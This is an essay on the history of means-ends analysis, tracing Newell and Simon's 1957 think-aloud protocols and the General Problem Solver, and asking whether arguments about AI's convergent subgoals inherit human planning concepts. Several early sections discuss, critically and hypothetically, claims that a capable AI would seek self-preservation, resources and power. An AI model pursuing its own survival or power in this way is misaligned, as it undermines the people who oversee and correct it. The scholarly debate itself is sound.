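# Human Problem-Solving Protocols and the Origin of AI's Means-Ends Planning Concepts

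## Goals, subgoals and the question of a human model

In means-ends analysis, a problem solver compares the present situation with the goal, finds a difference between the two, and looks for an action that will reduce it. Allen Newell and Herbert Simon, two of the founders of artificial intelligence, arrived at the method in the summer of 1957. In his memoir *Allen Newell* (1997), Simon recalled that they drew it from one person's think-aloud protocol, a verbatim record of what the person said while solving logic problems. With the programmer Cliff Shaw, they built the method into the General Problem Solver (GPS), a program for many kinds of problems, and other researchers later carried parts of it into AI planning.

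That history fits awkwardly with one of the best-known accounts of what a very capable AI would do, Bostrom's (2012) *The Superintelligent Will*. The paper begins with a warning against anthropomorphism, the habit of reading human traits into things that lack them. Bostrom, a philosopher, pictures all human minds as a small cluster in a much larger space of possible minds. He thinks an artificial mind could be less human in its motives than a space alien, which would at least have evolved. It might want only to count the grains of sand on the island of Boracay. Yet by intelligence he means "skill at prediction, planning, and means-ends reasoning in general". The machine's goals can therefore be as strange as one likes, but its way of pursuing them has almost the same name that Newell and Simon gave to a method they found in a person.

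The likeness may be only verbal. Philosophers also discuss means and ends without reference to computers. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Instrumental Rationality* (2013) describes someone as instrumentally rational insofar as she adopts suitable means to her ends, and Bostrom glosses his kind of intelligence as something like instrumental rationality. Still, a writer who avoids attributing human motives to an AI might unknowingly attribute a human way of thinking to it. The same might be true of later writers who repeat the disclaimer. *Anthropomorphism and Mechanomorphism*, a page on If Anyone Builds It, the website of a book about AI risk, rejects the picture of a humanlike AI that hates people. It instead uses the vocabulary of planning to describe a new kind of entity, indifferent to people, that might kill them as a "stepping stone while pursuing ends of its own".

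### States, operators and subgoals

*Problem Solving and Learning* (Anderson, 1993) quotes Newell and Simon's own everyday example. A parent wants to take a son to nursery school. The difference between what the parent has and what the parent wants is distance, and a car changes distance. The car won't start because it needs a new battery. A repair shop has batteries, but its staff don't know that the parent needs one, so the parent needs a telephone to tell them.

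A *state* is one complete situation a problem can be in. At the start of this errand the boy is at home, the car is dead and the shop is unaware. The *goal* is a condition that some states meet and others don't, here that the boy is at nursery school. An *operator* is an action or rule that turns one state into another, and a *precondition* is a fact that must hold before the solver can apply it. The errand has three operators:

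| Operator | Precondition | What it changes |
|---|---|---|
| Telephone the shop | There is a working telephone | The shop knows about the battery |
| Have the shop fit a battery | The shop knows about the battery | The car runs |
| Drive to nursery school | The car runs | The boy is at nursery school |

The action in each row brings about the precondition of the row below it. The parent thinks from the bottom of the table to the top, then acts from top to bottom. Getting the car to run and letting the shop know are both *subgoals*, which the parent pursues because they help to reach a further goal. A *final goal* is one an agent pursues for its own sake. The chain of goals has to end somewhere, but nursery school is probably not a final goal either, since the parent presumably wants the boy to learn something or wants to get to work.

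If the parent knows the starting state exactly and nobody else interferes with the car, the errand is a *classical planning* problem. The planner must find a sequence of operators that leads from a known starting state to a goal, in a world that only the planner changes. It does this by *search*. Some operators apply in each state, and each leads to a new state where further operators apply, so the number of possible sequences grows quickly. With ten actions available at every step, there are a thousand sequences of three steps and ten billion of ten. A real parent could also feed the cat or repaint the car, but no sensible person considers such actions when planning the errand.

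A *heuristic* is a rule of thumb that steers search towards operators likely to help but doesn't guarantee a solution. Simon credits the mathematician George Polya's *How to Solve It* (1945) with introducing many people to the idea, and calls heuristic "the art of guided search". Means-ends analysis is one of several heuristics. The solver chooses an operator to reduce the difference between the present state and the goal, and if the operator's precondition isn't met, meeting it becomes the next subgoal. People also use a simpler heuristic, hill climbing, which Anderson describes as choosing whatever makes the present state more like the goal. A parent using hill climbing would set off on foot, because every step brings the boy nearer to the school. With means-ends analysis, the parent can make a phone call first because it serves a subgoal, even though it doesn't bring the boy any nearer.

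Anderson points out that "state" can refer to the outside situation or to the solver's internal coding of it, and that Newell and Simon usually meant the internal coding. They used a separate term, *task environment*, for the problem as it is, apart from how any solver represents it. If the battery is fine and the starter motor has failed, the parent's plan makes sense in the parent's representation but fails in the task environment. The same sentence can describe either the task environment or the solver's thinking. "You can't drive until the car runs" could be a remark about cars, in which case it holds for anyone who wants to drive one, including a robot. It could also describe a step in somebody's thinking, and then whether a robot takes the same step is an open question.

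### The inheritance argument

*Instrumental convergence* is the thesis that agents with very different final goals will tend to pursue some of the same subgoals. Bostrom includes self-preservation and acquiring resources among these, arguing that an agent can usually do more to achieve its final goals if it still exists and has more resources.

Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, splits Bostrom's thesis into two claims. *Goal Realization* is the claim that certain things would help to achieve a wide range of goals. *Goal Pursuit* is the further claim that a wide range of intelligent agents would be likely to pursue those things. A running car would help a parent get to nursery school, the shops and work, which illustrates Goal Realization. How many parents would get a broken car repaired is a question about Goal Pursuit. Bostrom infers Goal Pursuit from Goal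 Realization, and Thorstad thinks the inference needs more support than it gets. Money would help Thorstad achieve many of his goals, but he wouldn't necessarily rob a bank if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people and the rule of law.

People still argue over this in much the same terms. In Quanta Magazine's *Why Do We Tell Ourselves Scary Stories About AI?* (2026), Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate and pioneer of neural networks, holds that any sufficiently intelligent agent able to create subgoals will realize that it must survive to achieve the goals people gave it, and so will adopt survival as a goal even if nobody supplies it. Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist at the Santa Fe Institute, replies that people don't work this way. Someone fetching a cup of coffee doesn't start by accumulating the world's resources. Mitchell suspects that the real model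 is the corporation that pursues shareholder value at any cost, an idea she takes from the science-fiction writer Ted Chiang.

The coffee example counts against Hinton's "any", since people are intelligent and create subgoals. Hinton could reply that people also look both ways before they cross the road to the café. Oddly, Mitchell finds too little of human thinking in the argument, whereas the puzzle about Bostrom's definition suggests there may be too much. Both criticisms could be right about different parts of the argument, since someone might keep the human way of breaking a goal into subgoals but leave out the human readiness to give up when a goal demands too much.

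The suspicion of too much can be stated as an argument with four premises. Call it the inheritance argument:

1. Researchers took AI's planning concepts from records of human problem solving.
2. What they took describes human thinking in particular, and not problem solving of any kind.
3. Arguments for convergent subgoals depend on those concepts.
4. They depend on the part of the concepts that is specific to humans.

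Therefore, arguments for convergent subgoals model AI on humans.

Premise 1 could be entirely true and the conclusion still false, if what researchers took from the records applies to any problem solver. The conclusion depends mostly on premises 2 and 4 together, because a concept can have a human part that nobody uses when arguing about AI. The conclusion, if it holds, would not make the convergence arguments wrong, but their strength would depend on how closely AI systems resemble people. That resemblance might be slight for a program that learned a board game from scratch, and considerable for a language model that learned from human writing.

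### What "inherit" could mean

Bostrom writes that an AI made by copying a human brain in fine detail might inherit the motives of its human template, and he lists this as one way of predicting what a superintelligence would do. He lists convergent instrumental reasons as a separate way, for cases where nobody knows much about the final goals. In the inheritance argument, a concept is inherited instead, which could mean three things. The claim could concern the concept's *history* (who formed it, and from what data), its *content* (what has to be true of something for the concept to apply to it), or the *evidence* for applying it to a particular thing, such as a language model.

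A concept's history can involve people even if its definition doesn't, and the reverse is also possible. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Church-Turing Thesis* defines an "effective method", a central notion in the theory of computation, partly as one that an unaided human being could carry out, yet computer scientists use the notion to prove things about machines. Means-ends analysis may have people in its history but not in its definition, depending on which definition one uses. In Simon's account, the solver finds in memory an operator that it has learned from experience reduces the kind of difference it faces. Without memory and experience, the definition describes only a procedure (compare, find a difference, choose an operator that reduces it) that a program could follow from a list somebody typed in. According to Simon, GPS began with information of that sort from its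 programmers, although later schemes let it learn which operators suited which differences.

Logicians call judging a belief by its origin the genetic fallacy, so the history alone may not settle which definition is right. Klement (2002), in *When Is Genetic Reasoning Not Fallacious?*, gives the example of a politician who adopts a position on gun control only because a study shows that her constituents would not elect her otherwise. The position may still be correct. But Klement also describes exceptions, two of which matter here.

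According to many contemporary theories, a word's causal history partly determines what it refers to. If "means-ends analysis" works like a name for whatever the human subject was doing in 1957, its history helps determine its meaning, but if the term is shorthand for a definition, its history need not affect its meaning. Deciding between these requires looking at how researchers use the term, and knowing when and where it originated won't help.

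The other exception concerns reliability. A belief that comes from a reliable process is probably true, so its origin can count in its favour. Klement notes that showing a belief came from a haphazard source removes a reason for holding it but seldom shows that it is false, since even a magic eight-ball gives the right answer half the time. A source discredits a belief only if it is wrong more often than right. On that reasoning, if the planning vocabulary came from one person's talk over a logic problem, the talk is weak support for using the vocabulary on machines, but it isn't evidence that the vocabulary fails to fit them. To treat it as such evidence, someone would have to show that concepts drawn from people usually go wrong when applied to machines.

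Evidence that a concept applies to a system has to come from that system. *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (Joe Carlsmith, 2022) defines "agentic planning" as making and executing plans, in pursuit of objectives, on the basis of models of the world. Carlsmith leaves open how much of human cognition fits that description, and names muddiness about such abstractions among his top candidates for ways his arguments might mislead. Thorstad similarly observes that many arguments for Goal Pursuit assume that artificial agents have goals and optimize them, which may not be obvious. The human origin of the concept doesn't matter if researchers have observed the system planning, but anyone who expects an AI to have and optimize goals only because people do is using that origin as evidence and has to defend the likeness.

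The history is still useful, because knowing that a concept began with a person at least suggests where to look for human traits that remain in it. Gigerenzer (1991), in *From Tools to Theories*, complained that philosophers had long treated the study of where ideas come from as irrelevant to the growth of knowledge.

### Where each premise faces its test

Premise 1 is a historical claim. The section on the think-aloud experiments checks it against what Newell and Simon did in 1957, and the section on earlier ideas of means and ends examines whether they had all or most of the method before they had the protocol.

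Premise 2 can fail in more than one way, so four sections bear on it. One examines how closely GPS matched a person, which indicates how much human detail got into the program. Another follows the passage from GPS to classical planning, which indicates how much of that detail survived. A third covers experiments on whether people solve problems by means-ends analysis, because a method that people seldom use can hardly describe human thinking in particular. A fourth covers neural networks, because if a system that never saw human data comes to plan in the same way, the description isn't peculiar to people.

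Premise 3 belongs to the section on what arguments for convergent subgoals assume about planning, and premise 4 mainly to the section on which human features those arguments keep or drop. Some of the claims seem to need no psychology. Carlsmith, quoted in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025), says that power is useful for accomplishing objectives "almost by definition". Others go further and call convergence a fact about the possible plans themselves. In *No instrumental convergence without AI psychology*, the researcher Alex Turner replies that something has to choose among the plans, and that how it chooses is a matter of psychology. But he uses "psychology" for anything that affects how an AI computes its next action, so even the rule "take the plan most likely to succeed" would qualify. Premise 4 requires a human psychology, and an argument can need a psychology in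 Turner's sense without needing a human one.

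## How think-aloud experiments led to means-ends analysis

Newell, Shaw and Simon wrote a program that solved logic problems before they had a detailed record of any person solving one. The Logic Theorist, which first ran in 1956, searched for proofs by working backwards from a theorem to the axioms. It proved 38 of the first 52 theorems in chapter 2 of Whitehead and Russell's *Principia Mathematica*. In *Elements of a Theory of Human Problem Solving*, Newell, Shaw and Simon (1958) presented the program as a theory of human thinking, but conceded that they had built it to prove theorems and had not fitted it to human data.

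Their evidence that the program solved problems the way people do was indirect. The program could find proofs, and it did better with a hint. It failed to prove one theorem from the axioms alone, then proved it in fifteen minutes once they added an earlier theorem that might help. Hints help people too, but two solvers can respond alike to a hint and still work quite differently. In *Human Problem Solving*, Simon and Newell later called the evidence for shared methods "slender". Their next step was to get the most detailed data they could on people solving the same problems.

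Such data were hard to get. A single step of thought may last only a few hundred milliseconds, and Simon recalled that psychologists had few ways to get even one observation per second from someone working on a task. Newell had some experience recording people. In the early 1950s, at the RAND Corporation, a think tank in Santa Monica, he helped run a full-scale simulation of an air-defence station and tape the crew's telephone conversations. The encyclopedia entry *Newell, Allen* treats those tapes as a forerunner of the think-aloud protocols. By the beginning of 1957, the team had started asking people to talk while they solved problems.

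### The logic task

They adapted the task from two psychologists, O. K. Moore and Scarvia Anderson, who had studied how individuals and groups solve logic problems. Newell and Simon (1961), in *GPS*, describe one session. An engineering student sits at a blackboard with two expressions on it:

(R ⊃ ~P) · (~R ⊃ Q)

~(~Q · P)

The student has to turn the upper expression into the lower one. This is a problem in elementary logic, but he doesn't know that. He knows the symbols only by their shapes, as horseshoes (⊃, "if … then"), tildes (~, "not"), dots (·, "and") and wedges (∨, "or"), and he has twelve rules for rewriting expressions. Rule 6, for instance, turns A ⊃ B into ~A ∨ B. Rule 7 pulls out a letter that two brackets share, so that (A ∨ B) · (A ∨ C) becomes A ∨ (B · C). He has practised the rules and done one other problem of this kind.

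The student asks the experimenter to apply a rule to a line on the board and writes nothing himself. If the move is legal, the experimenter writes down the result and the number of the rule. A tape recorder runs throughout. The disguise presumably keeps the student from using what he already knows about "if" and "not", so he has to rely on the rules alone.

Early in the session he wants to use rule 7, but the horseshoes prevent it. He asks for rule 6 on both halves of the line, which gives (~R ∨ ~P) · (R ∨ Q). Rule 7 almost fits, but one R has a tilde and the other doesn't. He looks for a way to change the plain R, decides that he should have used rule 6 on the left half only, and has the experimenter write that version instead. The two Rs then match, but a horseshoe on the right still prevents him from using rule 7. He scans the rules again and admits he is a bit lost.

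This short passage contains the pattern that Newell and Simon called means-ends analysis. The student has a rule in mind, sees what stops it from applying, and searches for another rule that would remove the obstacle. In the previous section's terms, he has found an unmet precondition and made meeting it a subgoal. Removing one difference also brings back another, a problem that the method allows.

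But much of the vocabulary in that description, including states, operators and goals, comes from the task. The experimenters supplied the starting line, the target and twelve operators, and they allowed only legal moves. Anyone who took part, however they thought, would have produced a sequence of states linked by operators, because the blackboard could record nothing else. The student contributed the choice of rules and the spoken reasons for it. So anyone using this experiment to support the inheritance argument should look for the human element in how he chose.

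### What happened in the summer of 1957

According to Simon, he and Newell extracted means-ends analysis during a workshop on organizational behaviour at the Carnegie Institute of Technology, "from the protocol of a single subject solving logic problems". He doesn't identify the subject, who may or may not have been the engineering student.

In the 1958 paper, Newell and colleagues were more tentative about the experiments. They wrote that all the available data on human problem solving were qualitative, and that nobody could yet test a program against them in detail. The problems Moore and Anderson had set were too different from those the Logic Theorist could handle. With Peter Houts, the team was still repeating and extending the experiments while changing the program to predict what people did in the laboratory.

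Simon and Newell had found a key mechanism of human thought in a protocol, yet a year later they wrote as though no detailed data existed. One transcript is enough to suggest a hypothesis, so the two accounts are compatible if the work with Houts was meant to test it. Simon and Newell's report on a summer school held at RAND in 1958, the Social Science Research Council's *Simulation of Cognitive Processes*, mentions two participants who wrote programs to be incorporated in "a larger General Problem Solver". By then the team had evidently gone a long way towards building the idea into a machine, and the 1958 paper suggests that they did so before they had checked it against many people.

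This is fairly good evidence for premise 1 of the inheritance argument, that researchers took AI's planning concepts from records of human problem solving, at least for means-ends analysis. But it rests on the memory of one of the two discoverers, in a memoir published forty years later, and the word "extracted" may make the process sound more passive than it was. Newell and Simon already believed that people solve problems by selective search, and had written a program based on that principle. Someone without that belief might have read the same transcript and missed the method. Still, the dates fit, and Simon had no obvious reason to credit an anonymous subject with an idea that he and Newell could have claimed as their own.

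The same history provides little support for premise 2, that the concept describes human thinking in particular. One student's transcript can't show what people in general do, let alone what only people do.

### Why they held that thinking aloud is not introspection

Psychologists once relied on introspection, in which trained observers examined and described their own mental processes. By the 1950s the method had been in disrepute for decades, so a team that asked people to talk about their thinking risked appearing to revive it.

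Newell and colleagues argued in a footnote that thinking aloud is as much a piece of behaviour as circling the right answer on a test. An introspector offers a theory of his own mind, which the psychologist has to trust. When the student at the blackboard says that an R needs a tilde, he isn't offering a theory, and the psychologist has to explain why he said it at that point. They added that what can be inferred from the remark about processes inside the student is a separate question.

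Ericsson and Simon developed this into a full defence in *Verbal Reports as Data* (1980). They pointed out that even the strictest behaviourists accepted some verbal reports, since a subject who says "yes" in an experiment is producing words, as is one who thinks aloud. Just as physicists need at least a rudimentary theory of the balance to weigh things, psychologists need a theory of how people produce speech to determine which reports to rely on.

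One of their examples concerns subgoals. If an experimenter asks, "Did you use X as a subgoal?" and the subject says yes, the answer is weak evidence, because the subject could have given it without remembering anything about the solution. The evidence is better if the experimenter asks whether there were any subgoals and the subject names X. It is best if the subject, unprompted, mentions trying to get X first and then says what happened after getting it. All three replies convey the same information, but the unprompted one is the hardest to explain unless the subject really had the subgoal. The engineering student's remarks about the tilde were also unprompted.

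### From transcript to program

Over the following years Newell and Simon turned the reading of transcripts into a method. Ohlsson (2012), in *The Problems with Problem Solving*, breaks it into four steps. Ohlsson is a psychologist who trained in the method at Carnegie Mellon University, as the Carnegie Institute had by then become. Applied to the logic task, the steps go roughly like this:

1. **Find the problem space.** A *problem space* is the solver's own representation of a problem, made up of the situation, the goal and the actions the solver will consider. The analyst reads the transcript for clues to it. Since the student talks about horseshoes and tildes, the analyst describes the lines on the board as patterns of shapes and leaves their logical meaning out.
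2. **Trace the path.** The analyst treats each remark as the result of applying some operator, and so turns the talk into a route through the problem space. Newell and Simon drew the route as a *problem behaviour graph*, with a box for each state of the subject's knowledge and a line for each operator. When the student regrets using rule 6 on both halves, the graph goes back to an earlier state and branches.
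3. **Infer the heuristics.** For each operator, the analyst gathers all the states in which the subject used it and looks for features they share. The guess is that the subject uses the operator whenever those features are present. The result is a list of rules, each with a condition and an action, such as "if a horseshoe blocks the rule you want, look for a rule that removes horseshoes".
4. **Run the rules.** A programmer turns the list into a program and compares its behaviour with the subject's.

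The last step is the strictest because a program with a missing step stops or goes astray, whereas the gaps in many explanations of a person's thinking go unnoticed until someone tries to act on them. Simon and Newell's summer-school report accordingly defined simulation as getting a computer to take the same inputs as a laboratory subject and give approximately the same symbolic outputs.

The earlier steps leave the analyst more freedom. As Ohlsson notes, people don't say everything they do, so the analyst must fill in the missing moves. Sometimes nobody can tell which feature of a situation prompted an action, or two different rules would each account for it. One safeguard is to compare the number of rules with the number of states they cover. Ten rules that account for two hundred states explain something, because they don't just restate the transcript as two hundred rules would.

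Fourteen years after the discovery, Waterman and Newell (1971) called protocol analysis "an informal art" in *Protocol Analysis as a Task for Artificial Intelligence*. They were trying to automate it, partly to save time and partly because a computer would apply fixed rules where a human analyst used judgement. They worked on puzzles in which letters stand for the digits in a sum. One rule for one subject was, in effect, that after learning which digit a letter stands for, the subject picks a column of the sum and works on it. Simon later described the attempt as only partly successful.

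Waterman and Newell also acknowledged that problem spaces and rules might look arbitrary, as if the analyst had imposed them on the data. They answered that these constructs come from a particular theory of human problem solving, which Newell and Simon had defended elsewhere. That answer is fair, but relying on the theory limits what the method can discover. An analyst who must describe every subject as using operators to move through a problem space will never find one who does something else. The analysis can reveal which rules a person used, and it can fail badly enough to cast doubt on the theory, but it can't by itself show that search is the right description of human thinking.

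Simon describes these formal methods as something the programme of experiments developed later, so he and Newell probably relied little on them in 1957. They most likely discovered means-ends analysis by reading a transcript and noticing a pattern.

### Can people report how they think?

Twenty years later, in the best-known attack on verbal reports, *Telling More Than We Can Know*, Nisbett and Wilson (1977) argued that people have little or no direct access to their higher mental processes. On this view, people explain their actions by judging what would plausibly have caused them, much as an onlooker would, rather than by remembering what went on in their heads. Their explanations are sometimes right, but only because the plausible cause happens to be the real one.

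Much of the evidence concerned attitudes. In an experiment by Daryl Bem and Keith McConnell, people wrote essays against their own opinions, and those who felt they had chosen freely to do so shifted towards the view in the essay. When asked what they had thought a week before, they gave their new opinion and reported no change. In another study, people who had agreed to a second round of electric shocks for a flimsy reason had weaker physiological reactions to the shocks than people who had a good reason, but they didn't describe the shocks as significantly less painful.

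Nisbett and Wilson also discussed problem-solving experiments that the psychologist Norman Maier published in 1931. Participants had to tie together two cords that hung from a ceiling, too far apart for anyone to hold one and reach the other. When people got stuck, Maier would casually brush against a cord and set it swinging. Many then solved the problem within a minute by tying a weight to one cord to make a pendulum. When asked how they had thought of this, most didn't mention the swinging cord. One, a professor of psychology, reported an image of monkeys swinging through trees.

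If Maier's subjects couldn't say where their solutions came from, perhaps the engineering student couldn't either. Ericsson and Simon replied that this depends on what people are asked, and when. In their model, people can report what they are attending to, which is the contents of short-term memory. They distinguished three levels of report. At level 1, a person voices thoughts that are already in words. At level 2, the person must first put something into words, such as a visual image. At level 3, the person must do extra work, such as selecting certain thoughts or explaining them. People asked to explain an influence they never noticed can only infer it, and Ericsson and Simon attributed the inaccurate reports in the literature to such requests.

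Their model predicts where transcripts will have gaps. A person who multiplies 17 by 45 in their head might mention 315, the product of 7 and 45, on the way to 765, but a person who adds 3 and 4 has no intermediate step to report. Practice also creates gaps, because a familiar procedure stops passing through short-term memory. Recognizing something or recalling it from long-term memory leaves no intermediate steps to report either.

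The two sides disagree less here than they seem to. Neither would expect Maier's subjects to say that the swinging cord gave them the idea, even if they had been thinking aloud. The transcript would be blank at the point where they got the idea. Likewise, the engineering student's talk shows that he wanted rule 7 and saw an R without a tilde, but it can't show what made him think of rule 7.

That matters for Simon's definition of means-ends analysis, the one that includes memory and experience. A transcript can support the claim that people notice a difference and choose an operator. It is poor evidence about retrieval from memory, the part of the definition that sounds most like a human mind, because Ericsson and Simon themselves say that retrieval leaves little or nothing to report.

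### Same words, different processes

Even if everything the student said accurately reported what he was attending to, more than one process could have produced the same words. In *Herbert Simon's Computational Models of Scientific Discovery*, Downes argues that protocols are insufficient evidence for the psychological processes Simon inferred from them. He mainly criticizes a program meant to reproduce the biochemist Hans Krebs's discovery of the ornithine cycle, by which the body makes urea. Instead of speech, Simon and a colleague relied on a historian's account drawn from laboratory notebooks, published papers and interviews held years later. An assistant, Kurt Henseleit, did much of the experimental work and kept the notes for it, so Downes doubts that the records show how any one person thought.

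His objection is much stronger against notebooks than against a tape of someone thinking aloud. Scientists write notes to record results, hours or days after having the thoughts, whereas the student spoke as he worked and nobody else was solving the problem. A weaker form of the objection still applies to the tape, because a program that reproduces the student's moves shows that its rules are *sufficient* to produce them, and other rules might be too.

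Newell and colleagues knew the standard warning that similar results don't imply similar processes. They replied in 1958 that showing a mechanism is sufficient is strong evidence for it when no rival theory can show the same. Almost the only other fully specified method for finding such proofs was exhaustive search, which they estimated would take hundreds or thousands of years to prove theorems that the Logic Theorist proved in minutes. Their argument was reasonable at the time, but it depended on the lack of competitors, so it weakens whenever somebody writes a program that does the same task differently.

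Simon and Newell later wrote that, to the extent that a solver is adaptive, the demands of the task determine its behaviour more than its own internal characteristics do. Watching people solve problems therefore reveals much about the problems but little about the people, except where a task strains some limit such as short-term memory. This conclusion bears directly on premise 2 because, if it is right, a method that Newell and Simon found by watching a person might still owe its form mostly to the problem.

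### Does talking change the thinking?

A protocol would be of little use if the instruction to talk changed how people solved the problem. Ericsson and Simon predicted that thinking aloud might slow people down slightly but would not change the course of their thought. They predicted that asking people to explain themselves would change it, because people would then have to attend to things they would otherwise ignore.

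Later experiments have mostly supported them. In 2011 Mark Fox, Ericsson and Ryan Best pooled 94 studies, with nearly 3,500 participants, that compared people who talked during a task with people who worked in silence. Thinking aloud had practically no effect on performance (a correlation of −0.03). People who had to describe or explain their thoughts did better than the silent groups, and every kind of reporting tended to make the task take longer. Ericsson was testing his own theory, but the prediction was specific and could easily have failed.

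Insight problems, which people tend to solve all at once after being stuck, may be an exception. Jonathan Schooler, Ohlsson and Kevin Brooks found in 1993 that people solved fewer of them while talking, but that talking didn't hurt performance on problems people could work through step by step. The logic task is a step-by-step problem, so the instruction to talk probably didn't distort what the student did. But researchers who rely on thinking aloud may favour tasks that suit it, which tend to be those that look most like a search through a series of states.

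By 2012, according to Ohlsson, nobody was turning protocols into problem behaviour graphs. One problem was that the method produced a detailed model of each person but no systematic way to combine the models. It was also slow, which kept samples small. Language software has since removed much of the labour. In *Scaling up the think-aloud method*, from 2025, Daniel Wurgaft and colleagues had 640 people think aloud while playing the Game of 24, in which a player combines four numbers by arithmetic to make 24. Software transcribed the recordings and coded each one as a graph of the player's search, and its coding agreed moderately with that of human readers. Newell and Simon had a single transcript in the summer of 1957. With hundreds, researchers can study how much people differ in the way they search. The larger sample can't show whether "search" is the right word for what people are doing,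 because the coding assumes that it is, as Waterman and Newell's did.

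## How the General Problem Solver works and how closely it matched a person

Programming means-ends analysis requires deciding what counts as a difference, which operators to try for each one, and when to give up. Newell, Shaw and Simon explained their choices in a conference paper, which the magazine Computers and Automation reprinted in 1959. They wrote that they had built GPS to describe as closely as possible what their laboratory subjects said and did while working on logic problems. The heuristics of their earlier program, the Logic Theorist, had come largely from their own introspection.

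GPS separates its problem-solving method from the facts about any one subject. The method refers only to states (the paper calls them "objects"), operators, and differences between states. To apply GPS to logic, a programmer adds a description of logical expressions, the twelve rewriting rules, and a list of the ways two expressions can differ. The paper calls GPS "general" because the method stays the same when the subject changes from logic to trigonometry.

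### Three kinds of goal

GPS has three types of goal, and a method for each:

1. To *transform* one state into another, GPS compares the two. If they match, it has reached the goal. If they don't, it takes the most difficult difference it finds and sets the subgoal of reducing it. That should produce a new state, and GPS then sets the subgoal of transforming the new state into the target.
2. To *reduce a difference*, GPS looks in a table for an operator that affects that kind of difference, and sets the subgoal of applying it.
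3. To *apply an operator*, GPS compares the present state with the form that the operator requires. If they match, it produces the new state. If they don't, the mismatch is a further difference to reduce.

The third method can therefore lead back to the second, which can lead to the third again. GPS treats an unmet precondition like any other difference. Subgoals produce their own subgoals, forming a tree with the original problem at the top.

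For logic, the programmers supplied six kinds of difference and ranked them by difficulty:

| Difference, hardest first | Example | A rule that can reduce it |
|---|---|---|
| One line has a letter that the other lacks | P · Q and P | Rule 8: A · B becomes A |
| A letter occurs more often in one line | P ∨ P and P | Rule 3: A ∨ A becomes A |
| One line has a tilde where the other has none | R and ~R | Rule 6: A ⊃ B becomes ~A ∨ B |
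| The connectives differ | P ⊃ Q and P ∨ Q | Rule 6 again, or rule 5: A ∨ B becomes ~(~A · ~B) |
| The brackets group the letters differently | P ∨ (Q ∨ R) and (P ∨ Q) ∨ R | Rule 4, which moves the brackets |
| The order differs | P ∨ Q and Q ∨ P | Rule 1: A ∨ B becomes B ∨ A |

Within the top row, a missing letter ranks as harder than a surplus one. A difference inside part of a line ranks below any difference in the line as a whole. Newell and his co-authors gave GPS the links between differences and rules, but noted that a program could easily work them out. For example, the two sides of rule 1 differ only in order, so rule 1 belongs in the bottom row.

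In the first example, GPS has to turn R · (~P ⊃ Q) into (Q ∨ P) · R. It finds that R is on the wrong side and uses rule 1 to swap the two halves. The left half now has a horseshoe (⊃) where the target has a wedge (∨). The first rule in the table for changing a connective is rule 5, but it doesn't apply to a horseshoe. To use rule 5, GPS would first have to change the connective, which is what rule 5 was meant to do. It rejects that subgoal and moves on to rule 6, which turns ~P ⊃ Q into P ∨ Q. Applying rule 1 again puts Q first. The run takes sixteen goals, including the rejected one.

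A later version avoided the dead end with a feasibility test. *A Guide to the General Problem-Solver Program GPS-2-2* (Newell, 1963) describes this as a quick check that GPS makes before it sets the goal of applying an operator. The operator passes only if GPS has not already used it for the same goal and its main connective matches the expression's. Rule 5 fails the test here, which is partly why the later version needed only ten goals for the same problem.

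### What stops the tree from growing

Without some limit, GPS could have gone on forever trying to change the connective so that it could use rule 5 to change the connective. Its main safeguard is to compare difficulty. Newell reasoned that a subgoal should be easier than the goals above it, because it is supposed to solve only part of their problem. Before working on a new difference, GPS therefore looks for an earlier one to compare it with, preferably from a step already completed and otherwise from the nearest goal above. If the new difference isn't easier, GPS rejects the subgoal. Only differences have a difficulty, so GPS doesn't check the other two types of goal this way.

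GPS also has cruder limits: it stops after too many cycles or when the tree gets too deep, and it rejects expressions above a set complexity. It checks whether each new goal or expression duplicates one it already has. When it reaches the target, it passes success up the chain of goals to the top and quits. These limits matter for the later discussion of AI because a planner that stops at its goal and rejects subgoals harder than the problem behaves very differently from one that does neither.

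GPS keeps the history of every goal, and if it runs out of better options, it can return to one it rejected and continue past the test that stopped it before. A long run is therefore a series of episodes, each starting from some goal in the tree and continuing until the limits stop GPS again.

The 1959 paper concedes that its examples mostly follow the correct path and so hide how much trial and error went on. According to Computers and Automation, the step that accepts or rejects goals strongly affects how well GPS solves problems, because the methods generate far more possibilities than any program could explore. GPS therefore depends about as much on this step as on the famous part of means-ends analysis, finding a difference and an operator to reduce it.

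At least some of GPS's controls seem to have come from the work of getting a program to run rather than from studying people. People presumably do something like requiring a subgoal to be easier than its parent when they decide that a detour isn't worth the trouble. But Newell's manual describes three ways of measuring difficulty. Newell introduced each after experience with some special situation, and none seemed appreciably better than the others. Other features are plainly not human. GPS never erased a goal, and when memory ran short it moved old goals to auxiliary storage, which a student at a blackboard can't do.

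### The trace beside the transcript

In the paper that describes the engineering student's session, Newell and Simon compared what he said with the trace of a GPS run, a printed record of every goal the program set and every expression it produced. Both had to turn (R ⊃ ~P) · (~R ⊃ Q) into ~(~Q · P). The table follows the two from the start to the point where they get stuck:

| What GPS did | What the student said |
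|---|---|
| Found an R in the starting line and none in the target, and set the subgoal of deleting R | He wanted to eliminate one side of the line |
| Tried rule 8, keeping the left half, R ⊃ ~P. The Q was now missing, and GPS rejected the subgoal of adding it | He thought of rule 8 but decided against it, because he would lose either the Q or the P |
| Tried rule 8 again, keeping the right half, ~R ⊃ Q. The P was now missing, and GPS rejected the subgoal of adding it | (The same remark covers this step) |
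| Tried rule 7, which would merge the two Rs. The left horseshoe was in the way, so GPS used rule 6 on the left half | He looked for a way to get rid of both horseshoes, and asked for rule 6 on both halves so that he could try rule 7 |
| Tried rule 7 again. The right horseshoe was in the way, so GPS used rule 6 on the right half | (The same request covers this step) |
| Tried rule 7 again, found that one R lacked a tilde, and set the subgoal of changing its sign | Rule 7 almost fitted, but one R needed a tilde |
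| Used rule 6 backwards on the right half, which gave that R its tilde but brought back the horseshoe | He should have used rule 6 on the left half only, so he asked for that instead |
| Tried rule 7, met the horseshoe again, and rejected the subgoal of removing it | He tried rule 7 and saw that the horseshoe prevented it |
| Found nothing more to try for the differences it was working on | He scanned the rules, saw no way forward and felt lost |

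The ranking explains both rejections of rule 8. GPS was trying to remove a surplus letter, and either half of the line would have left it with a missing letter to add, which ranks as harder. Rule 7 is a less obvious way to remove R. It turns two Rs into one, which is progress but still leaves one R to remove.

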